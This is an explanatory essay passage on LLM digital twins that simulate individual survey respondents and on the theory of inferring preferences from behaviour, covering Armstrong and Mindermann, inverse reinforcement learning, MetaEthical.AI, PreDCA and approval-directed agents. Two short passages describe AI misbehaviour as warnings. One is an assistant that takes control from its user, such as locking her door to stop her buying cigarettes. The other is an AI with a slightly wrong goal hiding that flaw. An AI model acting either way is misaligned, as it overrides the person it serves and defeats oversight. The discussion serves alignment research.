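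The interview might already have contained answers to the survey questions. For the paper's November 2026 revision, the researchers checked all 54,694 pairs of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to something the interviewer had asked.

### What the ratio hides

The revision replaces the original model, GPT-4o, with Claude Opus 5.5 and adds a baseline, which is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone. In the table below, the third column divides each accuracy by the participants' own consistency. The last column shows each method's improvement over the baseline as a share of the gap between the baseline and that consistency.

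| Basis for the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuning on participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The person, two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

Someone who uses no information about the person can therefore score 75 per cent. Only the remaining 25 points depend on the individual. The interview gains about half of them, for a score of 87 per cent, and demographics gain almost none.

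The newer model also made little difference. Agents with the interview matched 68.85 per cent of answers in the original paper and 69.4 per cent in the revision. The comparison is rough because the participants' own consistency differs between the versions too. Still, adding survey answers to the interview seems to have improved accuracy more than two years of progress in language models did. A lack of information about the person may therefore limit accuracy more than the model does.

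A model can also predict a person's answers more accurately than the person repeats them. Suppose the woman answers yes to some question four times out of five, more or less at random. Her answers on two occasions will agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that always predicts yes will be right with probability 0.8, so its normalised accuracy is 0.8 / 0.68, or 118 per cent. A high normalised accuracy can therefore result from people's inconsistency as well as from a good model.

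The ratio also depends on how long participants wait before answering again. Park and colleagues compared their two-week results with reliability estimates from General Social Survey panels questioned every two years. Their participants were more consistent than those estimates on 108 of 131 shared questions. If the participants had answered again after two years instead of two weeks, they would probably have repeated fewer answers, and the same model would have had a higher ratio.

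Average accuracy also weights every question equally. If a model matches 69 per cent of a person's answers, the average doesn't show whether the 31 per cent it gets wrong include the ones that person cares about most.

### Predicting an average and predicting a person

Suppose 600 of 1,000 smokers want nicotine patches. A set of 1,000 digital twins could get this total right while assigning the 600 requests at random. On average, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 per cent of the twins would then match their own smokers. That would be good enough for a researcher who only needed to know how many patches to order, but a grocery assistant would do better to ignore the twins and order patches for everyone, which would suit 60 per cent.

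Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, also note that shuffling answers between people leaves the average unchanged but destroys all information about individuals. They add that if every twin rates everything one point too high, the average is wrong, but the twins still put people in the right order, and a researcher can correct the error with a few real answers.

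This distinction matters because, according to *Mind the Gaps* (2026), the earliest language-model simulators targeted populations, and researchers judged them by whether they reproduced the overall spread of answers. Matching that spread more closely can make individual answers less accurate, as it would if the assistant ordered patches for a random 60 per cent of people instead of for everyone.

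Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) at Columbia University built *Twin-2K-500*, the main public dataset for testing simulations of individuals. They surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves, for about two and a half hours each in total. The 500 questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences, classic experiments on biased judgement, and whether people would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The fourth wave repeated the questions about biases and prices. The team held back the answers to these questions for testing and simulated each person from the rest of their answers.

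The twins scored 71.7 per cent and the participants' own retest 81.7 per cent, which gives a normalised accuracy of about 88 per cent. This looks like Park and colleagues' result, but the Columbia group gives partial credit for near misses. Its measure is

accuracy = 1 − |twin's answer − person's answer| ÷ range of the scale

so a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 scores 0.83. On this measure, even a poor guess can look respectable.

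The same group then ran a much harder test, reported in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). They invited the original participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. They used GPT-4.1 to simulate the twins' answers to the same questions, and compared the twins with simpler methods. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the participants' answers, which is 1 if the twins rank people perfectly and 0 if their ranking is no better than chance.

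| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| The same prompt for everyone | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| The person's full survey answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full survey answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over a prompt with no information about the person. Their advantage over demographics was small enough to be due to chance. The correlation improved more, to 0.197, but was still weak. Peng and colleagues compare it to the link between height and intelligence.

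Correlation can rise without much change in accuracy. Suppose two people rate how little control they feel they have, and answer 2 and 4. Twins built from demographics might predict 3 for both, while twins built from full survey answers might predict 3 and 5. Every prediction is off by one point, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. Ranking people correctly would help a company pick the most likely buyers from a list. The walker's assistant serves only one woman, so it has nobody to rank her against and needs to predict her actual answer.

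Peng and colleagues estimate that even the twins' average answer to a question was only about as reliable as the average from ten real people.

The researchers tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off did best overall, with a correlation of 0.232. They also trained XGBoost, a conventional machine-learning method, on up to 650 participants' real answers to each new question, and its predictions for other participants still had a correlation below 0.29. Either the 500 survey answers contain little information about these outcomes, or neither method could extract it. The twins were given no answers to the new questions, but they matched the correlation that XGBoost reached after training on about 180 people.

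Later results are broadly similar. Wang and colleagues reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from the Twin-2K-500 data and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about which people differed from the average. They suspected that many of these tasks had no obvious connection to the information about each person, so they added a more favourable test on what members of each American political party believe the other side thinks of them, where a participant's party is directly relevant. Newer models and richer information improved some aspects of performance, but did not reliably reduce the number of real people a researcher would need to survey.

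These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, whose interviews closed half the gap to the participants' own consistency. The most plausible reason is that a two-hour conversation about someone's life and politics covers many of the topics in a survey of social attitudes, while few personality questions bear on whether someone would share a given article. Park and colleagues note that interviewing people about fashion would not be worthwhile for a task about exercise. The twins of young smokers also benefited from seeing each person's ratings of similar messages. Twins seem to do best when the evidence about the person is closely related to the question. The assistant may therefore use years of grocery orders to predict the next one well, but predict badly whether she would lend her brother money if he has never asked for a loan.

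Park and two of his co-authors founded Simile, a company that develops AI simulations of human behaviour, and a fourth author holds shares in it. They designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but have revised the paper since. They offer the survey responses to academic researchers but have not released the interviews, so outsiders cannot rebuild the agents. The Columbia group criticised twins built from its own dataset, and published the data and code.

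### Training a model on human choices

Perhaps the trouble is that ordinary language models learn mostly from what people write and not from what they choose. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, to predict people's choices in psychological experiments. They assembled the training data, Psych-101, from 10.7 million choices that 60,092 participants made in 160 experiments, and described every experiment in plain language.

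They trained the model, called Centaur, on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. Its average error was 0.44, against 0.58 for Llama without the training and 0.56 for the specialised models that psychologists use for particular experiments. The error is a negative log-likelihood, so 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of *e*<sup>−0.44</sup>, or about 64 per cent. The equivalent figures are 56 per cent for Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models.

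Centaur also predicted people's behavior better than Llama in experiments outside its training data. After training on the spaceship version of a task, it still predicted choices in a version about magic carpets. It also predicted choices between three options after training on a similar task with two, and did better than Llama on logical reasoning, a subject deliberately left out of its training data.

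Centaur adapts to individuals to some extent, because it predicts each choice from the same participant's earlier choices in the experiment. Binz and colleagues also ran the model on its own earlier choices instead of a participant's, to check whether it reproduced the variety found in a population. In one learning task, some simulated participants planned ahead, some repeated choices that had recently been rewarded, and others mixed the two strategies, as real participants do. But a model can reproduce this variety without any simulated participant matching a specific real person.

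The wider claims for Centaur are disputed. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that the model leads towards a unified account of behaviour without cognition, and note that Binz and colleagues toned down their original claim before formal publication. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing human behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. Sharing those mechanisms matters less for predicting familiar purchases than for predicting choices in situations unlike the training data, where two models that fit the same past choices can make different predictions.

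When Peng and colleagues used Centaur, a model trained on human choices, as the base model for their digital twins, it did worse than GPT. They suggest that the older Llama model Centaur is built on, their prompt format or the unfamiliar questions may explain this, so the result does not show that training on human choices cannot improve twins. Fine-tuning on participants' own answers gave the highest accuracy in Park and colleagues' revision.

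### How simulated people differ from real ones

Twins' errors tend to go in particular directions, one of which is towards the middle. In the Columbia studies, twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins' answers differed by 0.252 on average from those of the people they represented, but by only 0.175 from those of a model given no information about any person. So an unusual person's twin answered mostly like a typical respondent, with some adjustments.

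Low variation can also make experimental effects look too large, because researchers often divide the size of an effect by the spread of the answers. In Park and colleagues' original tests, people and agents showed the same four of the five experimental effects. But an effect of 0.40 standard deviations in people was 1.48 in the agents, and one of 0.33 was 2.97.

Simulations also err towards the stereotype of a person's group. The Columbia twins differed by only 0.132 from twins built from demographics alone, so the hundreds of other answers changed them little. The Columbia twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Interviews can reduce this unevenness. In Park and colleagues' original paper, the gap in survey accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted political groups was 12.35 percentage points for simulations built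 from demographics and 7.85 for those built from interviews.

The twins were also more likely than their human counterparts to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were more accepting of algorithms in hiring and reported using Netflix and TikTok less. Correlations between the twins' answers and their counterparts' were lower on questions where one answer was socially desirable.

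The twins were also too rational. They tended to give correct answers to factual questions that people got wrong, and they failed to reproduce the attraction effect, in which adding a clearly inferior third option makes people favour the option it resembles. They strongly tended to stick with the default option in a famous experiment but not in a newly designed one. Peng and colleagues suspect that the famous result was in the model's training data, so a twin can appear to share a human bias when it is only reproducing a published finding.

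These last two distortions could mislead anyone trying to learn the smoker's preferences. Her twin might refuse the cigarettes only because the underlying model tends to give respectable, sensible answers. That refusal would look the same as one from a twin that had correctly predicted her wish to quit. A developer who chose the rule "do what she would say" would get something closer to "do what a sensible person would say", and might not notice because the advice would seem good.

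Park and colleagues found that interviews and surveys reduced several distortions, but that the simulations were still much too rational in the economic games. They suggest adding observed behaviour to self-reports. They cite earlier work in which a model predicted a person's behaviour from records of their everyday computer use. Its predictions were accurate and its confidence was *calibrated*, meaning that predictions made with 70 per cent confidence come true about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration would help the walker's assistant even if its accuracy stayed modest, because it could act on confident predictions, such as which groceries to reorder, and leave her brother's letter for her return.

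### Decisions the tests do not reach

Most of these tests compare the simulation's questionnaire answers with the person's own. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues did not test whether an agent could pass for the person in live conversation, whether it would convince close friends, or whether it stayed accurate over time. A spouse might notice mistakes that a survey on social attitudes would not reveal.

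The stakes were also low. Participants in the economic games could win a bonus of up to $10. In the original paper, agents given an interview predicted choices in these games with about the same average error as agents given only demographics. In the revision, the simulations predicted people's choices no better than the whole sample's average choice did. These results may be peculiar to the games, in which the agents were too rational, but they give little reason to trust a simulation with a decision about a large loan. Medical researchers have tried to predict patients' treatment choices, which are closer to decisions where a mistake would be serious.

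Situations that are new to the person are even harder to test. The magic carpets were new to Centaur, but the participants were still playing a short game in a psychology study. The new Columbia studies are a better guide, and in them the twins' answers moved closer to typical ones. It is hard to compare a twin's predictions with the choices of a large group of people who have lost a parent or inherited a fortune, because researchers can't easily arrange such events. An AI with wide responsibilities would have to make predictions in these cases, where the person's past would help less than usual.

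Half of the participants in Park and colleagues' first wave finished the survey questions within 55 minutes, or about 15 seconds a question. The retest shows how stable these quick answers are over two weeks, but not what the same people would think after reading the arguments, talking to friends and changing their minds a few times. A developer who wants an AI to act on those later judgements has no recorded answers to score it against.

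## Why predicting behaviour does not settle what a person wants

Suppose the simulation made no errors, and the assistant had an accurate table of what the woman would do in every situation, including ones she will never face. The table shows that she would buy cigarettes on Tuesday at six, but would walk past the shop if a certain friend were with her. It still doesn't settle whether the assistant should add a pack to her grocery order, because it lists her actions without marking any as mistakes.

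### A complete table of behaviour

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an AI with unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The AI has to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because real systems have neither the table nor the computing power, but he thinks even this version is far from solved.

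The table would be enough if the AI only had to match the person. A perfect model of her behaviour would do exactly what she does, including making her losing moves at chess. To do better than she does, the AI must decide which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, so it needs a model of her mistakes. Christiano calls this error model "the main affair" rather than an afterthought.

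Existing models of human error tend to be simple, and often assume that people choose at random with a bias towards better options. This works in narrow domains such as driving, where small swerves roughly cancel out and a program can still learn where the driver is going. Christiano doubts that such a model would suffice for designing a city or running a company. Ordinary machine learning can't supply a better one, because it scores models by how accurately they predict, and two models that predict the same actions get the same score even if they treat different actions as mistakes. He also warns against asking what the human brain is really optimising, since the most likely principled answer is reproductive success.

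An AI could give more weight to easy decisions when inferring what a person wants. Almost anyone offered the choice will decline to shoot themselves in the foot. But if people must say whether some remote digit of pi is even, and are shot in the foot for a wrong answer, about half will be shot. To avoid concluding that they wanted this, the AI has to allow for their limited ability to calculate instead of assuming that people always choose optimally. Buying cigarettes requires no difficult calculation, however, so this approach doesn't help determine what a smoker wants.

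### Cake or fruit

The simplest error model shows where the ambiguity comes from. Suppose a person chooses action *a* with a probability that rises with its reward *R*(*a*):

*P*(*a*) ∝ exp(*β* × *R*(*a*))

The number *β* measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At *β* = 0 the person chooses at random, and at very high values they almost never pick the worse option.

Someone offered cake or fruit takes the cake 70 per cent of the time. Dividing the two probabilities gives

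*β* × (*R*(cake) − *R*(fruit)) = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

Only the product of *β* and the difference in reward affects the choice, so these explanations all fit:

| *β* | *R*(cake) − *R*(fruit) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | Mildly prefers cake |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | Strongly prefers cake but chooses erratically |
| −1 | −0.85 | Prefers fruit and tends to choose badly |

A thousand more desserts would measure the 70 per cent more precisely without favouring any row of the table.

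The difference between 0.85 and 8.5 would be only a matter of units if the person were equally reliable in every choice, but their reliability can vary. Suppose they book train seats carefully, with *β* = 1, and their bookings show that a window seat is worth 3 points to them. If they choose desserts just as carefully, the cake is worth 0.85 points and the seat matters more. If they are tired by dessert and *β* has fallen to 0.1, the cake is worth 8.5 points, and an assistant that can arrange only one should arrange the cake.

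A negative *β* means that a person tends to choose the options she values less. That would be an odd description of someone choosing a dessert, but it fits a smoker who says at breakfast that she wants to quit and then smokes at six o'clock, if she meant what she said.

### Every reward function fits

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result. They model a person as a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The reward function gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner turns a reward function into a policy *π*, which specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

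An AI that has a perfect description of the environment and of *π*, the person's policy, would learn nothing more from watching the person, but it still couldn't rule out any reward function. For any reward function *R*, there is a planner that ignores *R* and outputs *π*, and this planner fits the behaviour exactly.

The possible harm is large. The *regret* of a course of action is the reward it gives up compared with the best one available. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, some reward function that behaviour cannot rule out makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible.

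Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Some are harmless. Doubling every reward, for example, leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged. Others disappear if one can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. The ambiguity between planner and reward remains however many environments the AI observes, because the person can make new mistakes in each one. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as an instance of David Hume's argument that no description of what is can establish what ought to be.

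### Why simpler explanations do not help

When many curves pass through the same data points, scientists usually prefer a simple one. An AI could likewise prefer the simplest planner and reward function that fit the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs something, and show that three absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair can be.

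| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the smoker |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what she does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She always does what she wants least |

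Write *K* for complexity. The proof has three steps:

1. Any pair that fits her behaviour also produces it, when a program applies the planner to the reward function. This takes only a few extra lines of code, so *K*(*π*) is at most *K*(*p*, *R*) plus a small constant.
2. A short program can build each of the absurd pairs from *π*. The greedy pair, for example, needs only a loop that finds the highest reward and a test of whether an action is the one *π* would choose. The complexity of each absurd pair is therefore at most *K*(*π*) plus a small constant.
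3. Combining these, each absurd pair is at most slightly more complex than any other pair that fits, including the simplest one and the true one.

Suppose the true pair is the planner *p* and the reward function *R*. Let −*p* be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. Given the reward function −*R*, it changes the signs back and behaves just as *p* does with *R*. The two sign changes add almost no code, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what the smoker wants from its exact opposite.

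The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single character stands for the right answer. It also shows only that the true pair cannot be much simpler than the absurd ones. Simplicity would favour the absurd pairs only if the true pair were noticeably more complex, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue but do not prove.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" argues that the true pair of planner and reward function must include the size of each mistake a person makes. It cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with an apparently larger effect for chocolate than for wine. The policy already includes every offer these people would make, but the true pair must also specify how much of each offer is error, and this seems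 to require judgements that the policy doesn't contain. These judgements vary between cultures and can change, since Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some people changed their minds about which of two choices was rational after hearing an argument. If this makes the true pair 1,000 bits longer than an absurd pair, a rule that halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit will make the absurd pair 2<sup>1000</sup> times as probable.

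This is plausible but not certain. If the brain contains something like a planner and a reward function, the shortest description of a person's behaviour may include them, in which case the true pair would add no length. The AI would still have to choose between the true pair and others that are equally simple, though a modest further assumption might settle the choice.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. If the AI penalises only complicated reward functions, it will choose the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero. If it penalises only complicated planners, it will choose the greedy pair. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider penalising slow programs, and find that this doesn't rule out the absurd pairs.

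An assistant with a wrong model of a person's errors may restrict what they can do, as well as buy them the wrong groceries. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that an AI which maximises an irrational person's reward function can gain by taking control away from that person. For example, an assistant that treats every cigarette as a lapse has a reason to lock the front door to stop the person going out to buy some. They note that their mathematics doesn't yet represent self-determination, so it doesn't penalise the assistant for locking the door.

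### Assumptions that people share

People work out what others want every day, and often agree about it, even though the theorem applies to them too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, premises about what counts as a mistake and which preferences are likely, and that no one can learn these from behaviour alone.

A shopper who offers more for a box of chocolates after writing down a high number may have been biased by the number, or may sincerely like paying more after seeing high numbers. Both explanations fit the behaviour, but hardly anyone would take the second seriously, because they find no such desire in themselves. This agreement makes sense if Soares is right that people model others with the machinery they use for themselves, since that machinery is similar from one person to the next.

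An AI could use the same assumptions if it learned how people interpret each other. Language models have plenty of material to learn this from, since people in novels, letters and advice columns often explain why others act as they do. The system by Zhao and colleagues that guessed at motives from computer use presumably benefited from such material. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the developer has added the premise that people's interpretations are roughly correct.

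The premise works best when a person's preferences are already obvious, as with the chess player who wants to win. The smoker's friends may disagree about whether she is weak-willed or has never really meant to quit. Her own view may not settle it either, since Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people are partly blind to their own biases and that the order of questions can change how they describe their values. An AI would have to combine these conflicting judgements somehow, and Armstrong has since tried to work out how.

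### Writing the mistakes into the model

A programmer can specify particular mistakes instead of relying on people's general sense of each other. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* uses the same choice rule as the cake example and represents temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, a pattern in which rewards lose value steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A reward *d* days away might count for 1 ÷ (1 + *d*) of its full value. Then $100 today is worth more than $110 tomorrow, by 100 to 55, but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days, by 3.44 to 3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, the person changes their mind and takes the $100.

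People may or may not foresee that they will give in to temptation. In the paper's grid world, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop and she eats doughnuts instead. Beth has similar preferences but expects to be tempted, so she takes a longer route to the café. Alice's route is evidence that she wanted to go to the café, even though she never arrives, because if she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch closer to where she started.

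The program can therefore infer that an agent prefers the option it chose less often. When an agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that the agent preferred doughnuts. The 0.59 is only slightly above even odds, and it depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about noise, since it rose when they made large random errors less likely at the outset.

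The program also makes a normative assumption. It treats the undiscounted value of a meal as the agent's preference and the extra pull of a nearby doughnut as a bias. Most people would probably agree, but someone who admires spontaneity could say that Alice really prefers to eat whatever smells good on the way, and her walk would fit that explanation too.

Modelling specific mistakes is still much better than treating them as random noise, provided the programmer has correctly anticipated which mistakes the person makes. The grocery assistant, for example, could learn from a few months of orders that its user overbuys when she shops hungry, and correct for it.

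### Newer methods and what they assume

Research on *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour, has since clarified what behaviour can reveal once the planner is fixed. Even then, more than one reward function fits the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that behaviour identifies rewards only up to a "state-dependent potential". This means that one can add a reward for entering a situation and subtract the same amount for whatever the person does there, without changing any choice.

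For example, these two sets of rewards predict the same shopping:

| Action | Likes bread | Likes the walk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Walk to the shop | −1 | 4 |
| Buy bread there | 3 | −2 |
| Leave without bread | 0 | −5 |

In both columns, a trip that ends with bread is worth 2 in total, a trip without bread is worth −1 and staying at home is worth 0, so the woman's behaviour can't show which column is right. An assistant that can have bread delivered needs to know which one is right, because bread without the walk is worth 3 in one column and −2 in the other.

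A common solution is to fix the reward of one action in every situation. If doing nothing is always worth 0, leaving the shop without bread must be worth 0, and only the column in which she likes bread fits. This assumption is reasonable unless she finds it embarrassing to leave a shop empty-handed. Another approach is to use data from different environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 proof that, if the environments differ enough, such data can guarantee that inferred rewards carry over to new environments, even if the data don't identify the rewards completely. In the bread example, it would help to see what she does when a neighbour offers her a loaf at the door.

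Neither approach tests the planner it assumes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the standard model of noisy choice can explain any behaviour in which every action has some chance of occurring. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that people choose as the model assumes. If they don't, the method still returns a well-defined reward function, but it may not match what they want.

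Most of this research also assumes that people's behaviour follows a fixed rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) instead considers a person who is still learning, and makes weaker assumptions than earlier work, which supposed that the learner was noisily optimal or greedy. Learning could be a useful clue to what a person wants, but not a conclusive one. A beginner at chess loses many games, but the losing moves disappear with practice, which suggests that the beginner wanted to win. Someone who is becoming addicted to a substance also changes steadily in one direction and gets better at obtaining it, without necessarily wanting to become addicted.

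### Looking inside the simulation

All these methods consider only what the person does. A simulation may also model how the person arrives at those actions, which can differ between two people who act alike. Fear or shame may keep some desires from ever affecting behaviour, so only the simulation's internal workings could reveal them.

Armstrong and Mindermann use a hand of poker to show that predicting what a person does may not reveal what she wants. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and only four tens would beat her. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and have worked out that four tens is unlikely, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have inferred from his confidence that he has the tens. The two motives are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call. If one could read Alice's thoughts as a program, one could check whether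 she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, but only if one knew which part of the program represents the cards, and a brain has no labelled variables.

### MetaEthical.AI

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI is an attempt to specify how an AI could read preferences from the inside of a brain. Ku introduces it in *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, and has written it as computer code to keep the philosophy precise. It assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the adult human brains in it. It then proceeds as follows:

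1. **Find the person's decision algorithm.** The program looks for a set of beliefs, preferences and rules for decision whose structure matches the causal processes in the brain. It favours algorithms that compress the person's behaviour well, and also applies *charity*, which means interpreting the person as being as coherent and rational as possible.
2. **Work out what the beliefs and preferences are about.** Some mental states refer simply to a sensation. The program builds more complicated meanings from these, such as "whatever is causing these sensations".
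3. **Find the person's standards for deciding what to value.** The smoker might hold, for example, that she should not act on a craving she would be ashamed of.
4. **Apply those standards.** The program considers many ways in which the person could develop, and gives more weight to those that satisfy the standards better without distorting the person's values in unrelated ways. The resulting values determine the AI's goal.

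This should exclude the absurd pairs. The indifferent planner is a table of actions, so its structure doesn't match a brain's. The mirror image of the true pair might match, but it is uncharitable because it would mean that the person fails at almost everything they try. Charity on its own would favour the greedy pair, in which nobody makes mistakes, so the match with the brain has to exclude that one. Much depends on how the program balances charity against the other criteria. Charity is a normative assumption, and so is the decision to follow a person's standards rather than their cravings.

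In the discussion of *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart*, a commenter objected that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they play, and that some of these games reward refusing to reconsider. Ku replied that the program follows only the correct reasoning from a person's standards and leaves out the distortions. Ku considers this an advantage over simulating the whole person, biases included. It is an advantage if the program can tell reasoning from distortion, but doing so is again the problem of identifying mistakes.

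Another commenter doubted that a brain contains enough information to settle what a person wants. In a simple thermostat, a metal strip bends with the temperature and flips a switch. Whether the thermostat "wants" the room warmer or cooler depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, and nothing in the strip shows which. Ku answered that people, unlike thermostats, can refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes their sensations. The commenter then pointed out that a being that could predict every particle in a brain would have no need to describe it in terms of beliefs or desires, and asked what would make an interpretation in those terms the best one. The commenter suggested having such a being model people by their own standards for what counts as a belief or a desire, which again relies on the assumptions that people share.

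Nobody can run MetaEthical.AI as written. Ku says that the program should be computable except for its measure of complexity, which could be replaced with a finite approximation. Ku also says that the running time may be beyond astronomical. At the time of the introduction, automated tests covered about 42 per cent of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones.

### PreDCA

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment, thinks one can infer an agent's utility function from its behaviour. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), an overview of her research, she acknowledges that one can always interpret an agent as wanting to do exactly what it does, but she disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion. She proposes a protocol called PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), which she has since renamed Physicalist Superimitation.

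Its central idea is to give a utility function *U* credit when the agent is unusually good at satisfying it, and to subtract a penalty for its complexity:

score(*U*) = *g* − *K*(*U*)

Here *g* = −log₂ *P*, where *P* is the probability that a randomly chosen policy satisfies *U* at least as well as the agent does.

Suppose someone picks an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a stall with 16 kinds of produce, four of which are red. Random picking would produce four red things with probability (1/4)<sup>4</sup>, or 1 in 256, so *g* is 8. If "pick red things" takes 3 bits to describe, its score is 8 − 3 = 5. Random picking would produce this exact sequence with probability 1 in 65,536, so *g* is 16, but describing the sequence also takes 16 bits, so its score is 0. For "avoid red things", every possible policy does at least as well as this person, so *g* is 0 and the score is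 negative.

The method therefore rejects both the greedy explanation and the reversed one by assuming that agents are better than chance at getting what they want, a mild normative assumption that most people would accept. But the method could accept the greedy explanation when applied to a whole lifetime of actions. If random policies choose each action independently, they are so unlikely to match millions of actions that the credit for "do exactly what this brain would do" could exceed the penalty for describing the brain. Drawing simple policies more often would reduce this credit, so the result depends on how one chooses the random policies.

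PreDCA puts this measure into a larger theory called infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an AI holds hypotheses about the physical world and about what programs output. To check whether a program is running somewhere, the AI asks whether the world would look different if the program had a different output. The protocol then has three steps:

1. **Detection.** The AI looks for its *precursors*, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. These include the person who switched it on, and also that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable.
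2. **Classification.** It decides which precursor is its user, by using a rough model of what humans are like and looking for the agent whose actions affect it most directly. It also discards hypotheses in which a hostile agent is simulating its whole world.
3. **Assistance.** It infers the user's utility function from the time before the AI existed, and maximises it. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing what the user wants later. If there are several users, it combines their utility functions.

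This approach requires much that nobody has developed yet. Kosoy has said that the definition of a precursor may have serious conceptual gaps, and that she has no concrete plan for building a good enough classifier. She also accepts that once the AI is confident about its user's preferences, it will defer to the user only as far as those preferences require. A utility function inferred from the user's past may not allow for changes of mind that the user would have had for good reasons.

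MetaEthical.AI and PreDCA could also give different answers about the cigarettes. If, by her own standards, the smoker should not act on cravings, MetaEthical.AI would probably leave the cigarettes out of the order. PreDCA might include them, because it treats success as evidence of what a person wants, and she is far better at buying cigarettes than at quitting.

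## Asking the simulated person and acting on the answer

MetaEthical.AI and PreDCA may disagree about whether the smoker's mistake is resolving to quit or buying cigarettes, but she could say which she considers the mistake. An AI that asks a simulation of her doesn't need a theory of her errors. It instead assumes that her answer is a good guide to what she wants, and her answer depends on how the AI asks.

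To use this method, someone has to choose a question *q*, put the simulated woman in some state *c*, such as rested or tired, and give her some information *i*. The AI then reads her answer and acts on it. In the earlier notation,

*E*(*S*) = *S*(*q*, *c*, *i*)

A perfect simulation would return the right answer for every combination of *q*, *c* and *i*. But those answers can contradict each other, so "what she would say" has no definite meaning until someone specifies all three.

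### Actions, outcomes and utility functions

The question can be about the AI's next action, about an outcome, or about everything the person values.

Christiano prefers to ask about actions. His 2014 essay *Approval directed agents* describes an AI called Arthur and its human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The walker's assistant might compare sending her brother the money, making an excuse, and telling him that she is away until next week. It would probably choose the last.

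Hugh doesn't have to state any goals or foresee where a long plan leads. But his judgment limits how well Arthur can do. At chess, Arthur plays the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not win. Christiano accepts this limit because he expects the failures to be milder. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does a mediocre job and people soon notice, whereas an AI with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem. Arthur also has a safe option when it is unsure, because Hugh would approve of the action "consult Hugh".

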